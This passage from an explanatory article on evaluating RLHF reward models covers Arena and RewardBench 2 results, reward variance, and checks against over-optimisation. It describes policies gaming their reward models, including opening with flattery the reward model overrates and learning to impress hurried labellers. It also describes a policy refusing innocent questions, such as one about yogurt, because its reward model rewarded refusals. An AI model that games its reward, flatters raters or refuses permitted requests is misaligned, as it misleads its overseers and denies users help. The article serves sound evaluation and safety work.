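| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

The differences are modest. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting one, which on the usual Elo scale means that people would choose it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement.

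Plain accuracy on the earlier human votes predicted the Arena score well, with a correlation of 0.77. Performance in each reward model's weakest categories predicted it slightly better, at 0.80, which fits the idea that a policy can exploit any weak spot. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the data barely predicted the Arena score. This makes sense because all the responses in this training came from one policy, so recognising a popular model's style doesn't help choose among them. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results.

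With nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the highest of many, because Frick and colleagues compared a dozen measures across a dozen subjects, so some of it is probably luck. Such correlations are fragile. Leaving out Athene 70B lowers the correlation between the table's two columns from roughly 0.6 to roughly 0.4. The human votes used for testing also came from Chatbot Arena, as the final votes did. That is an advantage for a developer who wants to please the site's visitors, but the correlation may be lower for other users.

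Frick and colleagues also used the checkable questions to measure best-of-n curves with up to 32 responses. On a set of Python programming problems, many reward models over-optimised, choosing worse programs as the number of candidates grew. InternLM2 7B scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs, and a rule that always chose the longer response picked the correct one in 31%. Yet the policy trained with InternLM2 7B came third in the human vote. A reward model can fail badly on one subject without much effect on an overall score if few voters test that subject. DPO may also have hidden the problem, because it trained on a fixed set of the starting policy's responses. Frick and colleagues note that methods which keep sampling from the changing policy may be more prone to over-optimisation.

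### Best-of-n is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* covers many more reward models but measures results with downstream benchmarks instead of human votes. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For best-of-n, a version of the *Tulu 3* model generated 16 responses to each question, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Average scores on *RewardBench 2* and on the downstream benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87.

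If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.87 means the reward model with the higher benchmark score also gives the better result in about 84% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure would probably be lower for two strong candidates, because the 113 models ranged from weak to strong and a wide range raises a correlation. Many of the models were also variants that the benchmark's own team had trained, so they aren't 113 independent tests.

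The results for reinforcement learning were quite different. The team trained the same *Tulu 3* model against each of 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some with top scores produced much worse policies.

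The reward models that performed poorly were all mismatched with the policy. Some had started from a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although it and the policy descend from the same base model. Others had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The mismatch seems to matter mainly once training changes the policy, because benchmark scores still predicted performance well in the best-of-n test, where the same policy wrote the responses. The reason it matters so much is unclear. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

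The plateau deserves some caution because, for each reward model, the team reported the checkpoint that scored best on the final tests across several training runs. This hides over-optimisation, since a policy that improves early and then collapses is scored at its peak. A reward model that allows a long, safe training run can therefore look no better than one where training must be stopped at exactly the right moment.

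### Reward variance

Another reason accuracy predicts reinforcement learning results poorly is that it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the gaps affect training. Best-of-n sampling depends only on which response scores highest, so stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order doesn't change the choice.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and two reward models both correctly prefer A, one by 0.01 and the other by 0.3. Training to the optimum with a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the first model's scores raises A's probability from 50% to 52.5%, while training on the second's raises it to 95%, even though both models have perfect accuracy on this pair.

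The gap also affects the speed of learning. If $p$ is the policy's probability of choosing A and training adjusts the log odds of A, the expected reward rises at a rate of

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

and the variance of the reward over the policy's responses is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. When the variance is small, the slope is small too and the policy learns slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that this variance, as well as accuracy, affects the results of RLHF.

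Variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. With a gap of 0.3, the slope is 0.075 when the policy chooses A half of the time, but only 0.0003 when it chooses A once in 1,000 responses. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another hardly at all. An evaluator can check this without human labels by sampling perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the policy and computing the spread of their scores. If the spread is small on every prompt, multiplying all the scores by a constant easily fixes it, but a spread that is large on some prompts and tiny on others is harder to fix because the policy will mostly learn from the prompts with large gaps.

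High variance is only useful if the scores are right. A large gap in favour of an overrated response teaches the mistake faster.

### Fresh comparisons from the policy

The direct way to find out whether a reward model survives optimisation is to ask people about the optimised responses. The evaluator can do this during a training run:

1. Save the policy at the start and at several later stages, spaced by average reward or KL divergence.
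2. At each stage, generate responses to the same held-out prompts, with the settings that users will get.
3. Make two kinds of pairs. In one, both responses come from the same stage. In the other, a later stage competes with the starting policy.
4. Mix all the pairs together, hide where they came from, and give them to labellers who did not supply the training data. Have two people judge a sample of the pairs at every stage, to measure agreement.
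5. Compare the labellers' choices with the reward model's predictions, stage by stage.

Pairs from a single stage are not enough. If every response at a late stage opens with flattery that the reward model overrates, the extra reward cancels out in pairs from that stage, and accuracy may look fine. The error shows up only when people compare those responses with earlier ones. Here is an invented run, with 500 pairs of each kind at each stage:

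| Stage | KL | Accuracy within the stage | Predicted win rate against the start | Human win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 72% | | |
| 1 | 5 | 70% | 68% | 64% |
| 2 | 15 | 68% | 80% | 69% |
| 3 | 40 | 65% | 89% | 66% |
| 4 | 100 | 61% | 95% | 51% |

By stage 4, the reward model predicts that the policy will win nearly every comparison, but people see no improvement compared with the start. Accuracy within the stage is still 61%, and someone who saw only that figure would think the reward model was weakened but usable.

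The difficult decision is between stages 2 and 3, because each human win rate has a standard error of about two points and the fall from 69% to 66% could be chance. The evaluator can settle it by having people compare the two stages directly. If they choose stage 2 in 55% of 1,000 new pairs, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 58%, and the developer should go back to stage 2. Fixing the stopping rule before the run makes it harder to blame a bad result on noise and carry on. For example, the rule could be to stop when the predicted win rate has risen by five points and the human win rate hasn't risen at all.

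A developer who wants to improve the policy further has to retrain the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did repeatedly. In the training data for their last version, about 15,000 of 65,000 comparisons included at least one summary optimised against the previous version. In more than half of those, both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy. Such comparisons train the reward model on the responses it used to overrate.

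The evaluator should set aside some of the fresh comparisons, splitting them by prompt, to check that retraining fixed the old errors. But a good score on them doesn't show that the new reward model will stay accurate through another round of optimisation, because the next policy will be optimised towards different high-scoring outputs. Testing that requires fresh comparisons of the next policy's outputs.

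Fresh labels can fail to reveal over-optimisation if the labellers are hurried. If a policy learns to impress them, the reward and the human win rate will both rise while the answers get worse, so experts should also review a sample from each stage.

### Keeping a second reward model out of training

Human comparisons at every stage cost money and take days. A cheaper check is to score the same responses with a second reward model that the policy has never trained against. If the training reward rises while the second model's score falls, the policy may be exploiting the first model.

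Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used this check on policies that balance several aims. Their method, MAESTRO, uses a separate reward model for each aim to train one policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". After training, they rescored the existing responses from MAESTRO and rival methods with reward models that none of the methods had used.

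MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the rival method Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. Rewards-in-Context trains the policy to write responses that would receive stated scores from particular reward models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy had learnt those models' scoring patterns instead of the qualities they were meant to measure.

The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used for training. On prompts from HH-RLHF, policies told to put harmlessness first refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative ones. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is the right response.

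Opposite signs are weaker evidence than they look, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero and two sound reward models could give the same response different signs. A fairer test is to check whether each model prefers a refusal or a useful answer to the same question. Lee and colleagues have better evidence from the held-out models, which scored the HH-RLHF responses worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness as the instruction put more weight on harmlessness. Since that instruction should have made the responses more harmless, the policy probably exploited the reward model it was optimised against.

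When two reward models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the yogurt case anyone can tell, but in general the evaluator should have people judge a sample of the disputed responses.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may make the same mistake. This is most likely when they started from the same language model or share training comparisons, labelling instructions, human labellers or an AI judge that supplied their labels. Even models trained on separate data can both overrate long answers if both groups of labellers did.

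In their summarisation experiments, Stiennon and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger reward model on the same comparisons. The two models chose the same summary in 71.4% of pairs from the optimised policy. If that rate and the models' agreement with labellers come from the same pairs, the larger model also disagreed with the labeller in about 61% of the cases where the smaller one did. If their errors were unrelated, it would have done so in 38%. Some of these disagreements will be odd choices by the labeller rather than mistakes by the models, but a second model trained on the same comparisons would still miss many of the first one's errors.

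A second model is a better check if its labellers, response models and base language model all differ from those of the first. The evaluator should test it on fresh human comparisons before relying on it, and developers should not use it for any training decision. If a developer saves 100 checkpoints and releases the one that the second model scores highest, that is best-of-100 selection against the second model, and the second model's errors affect the policy too.
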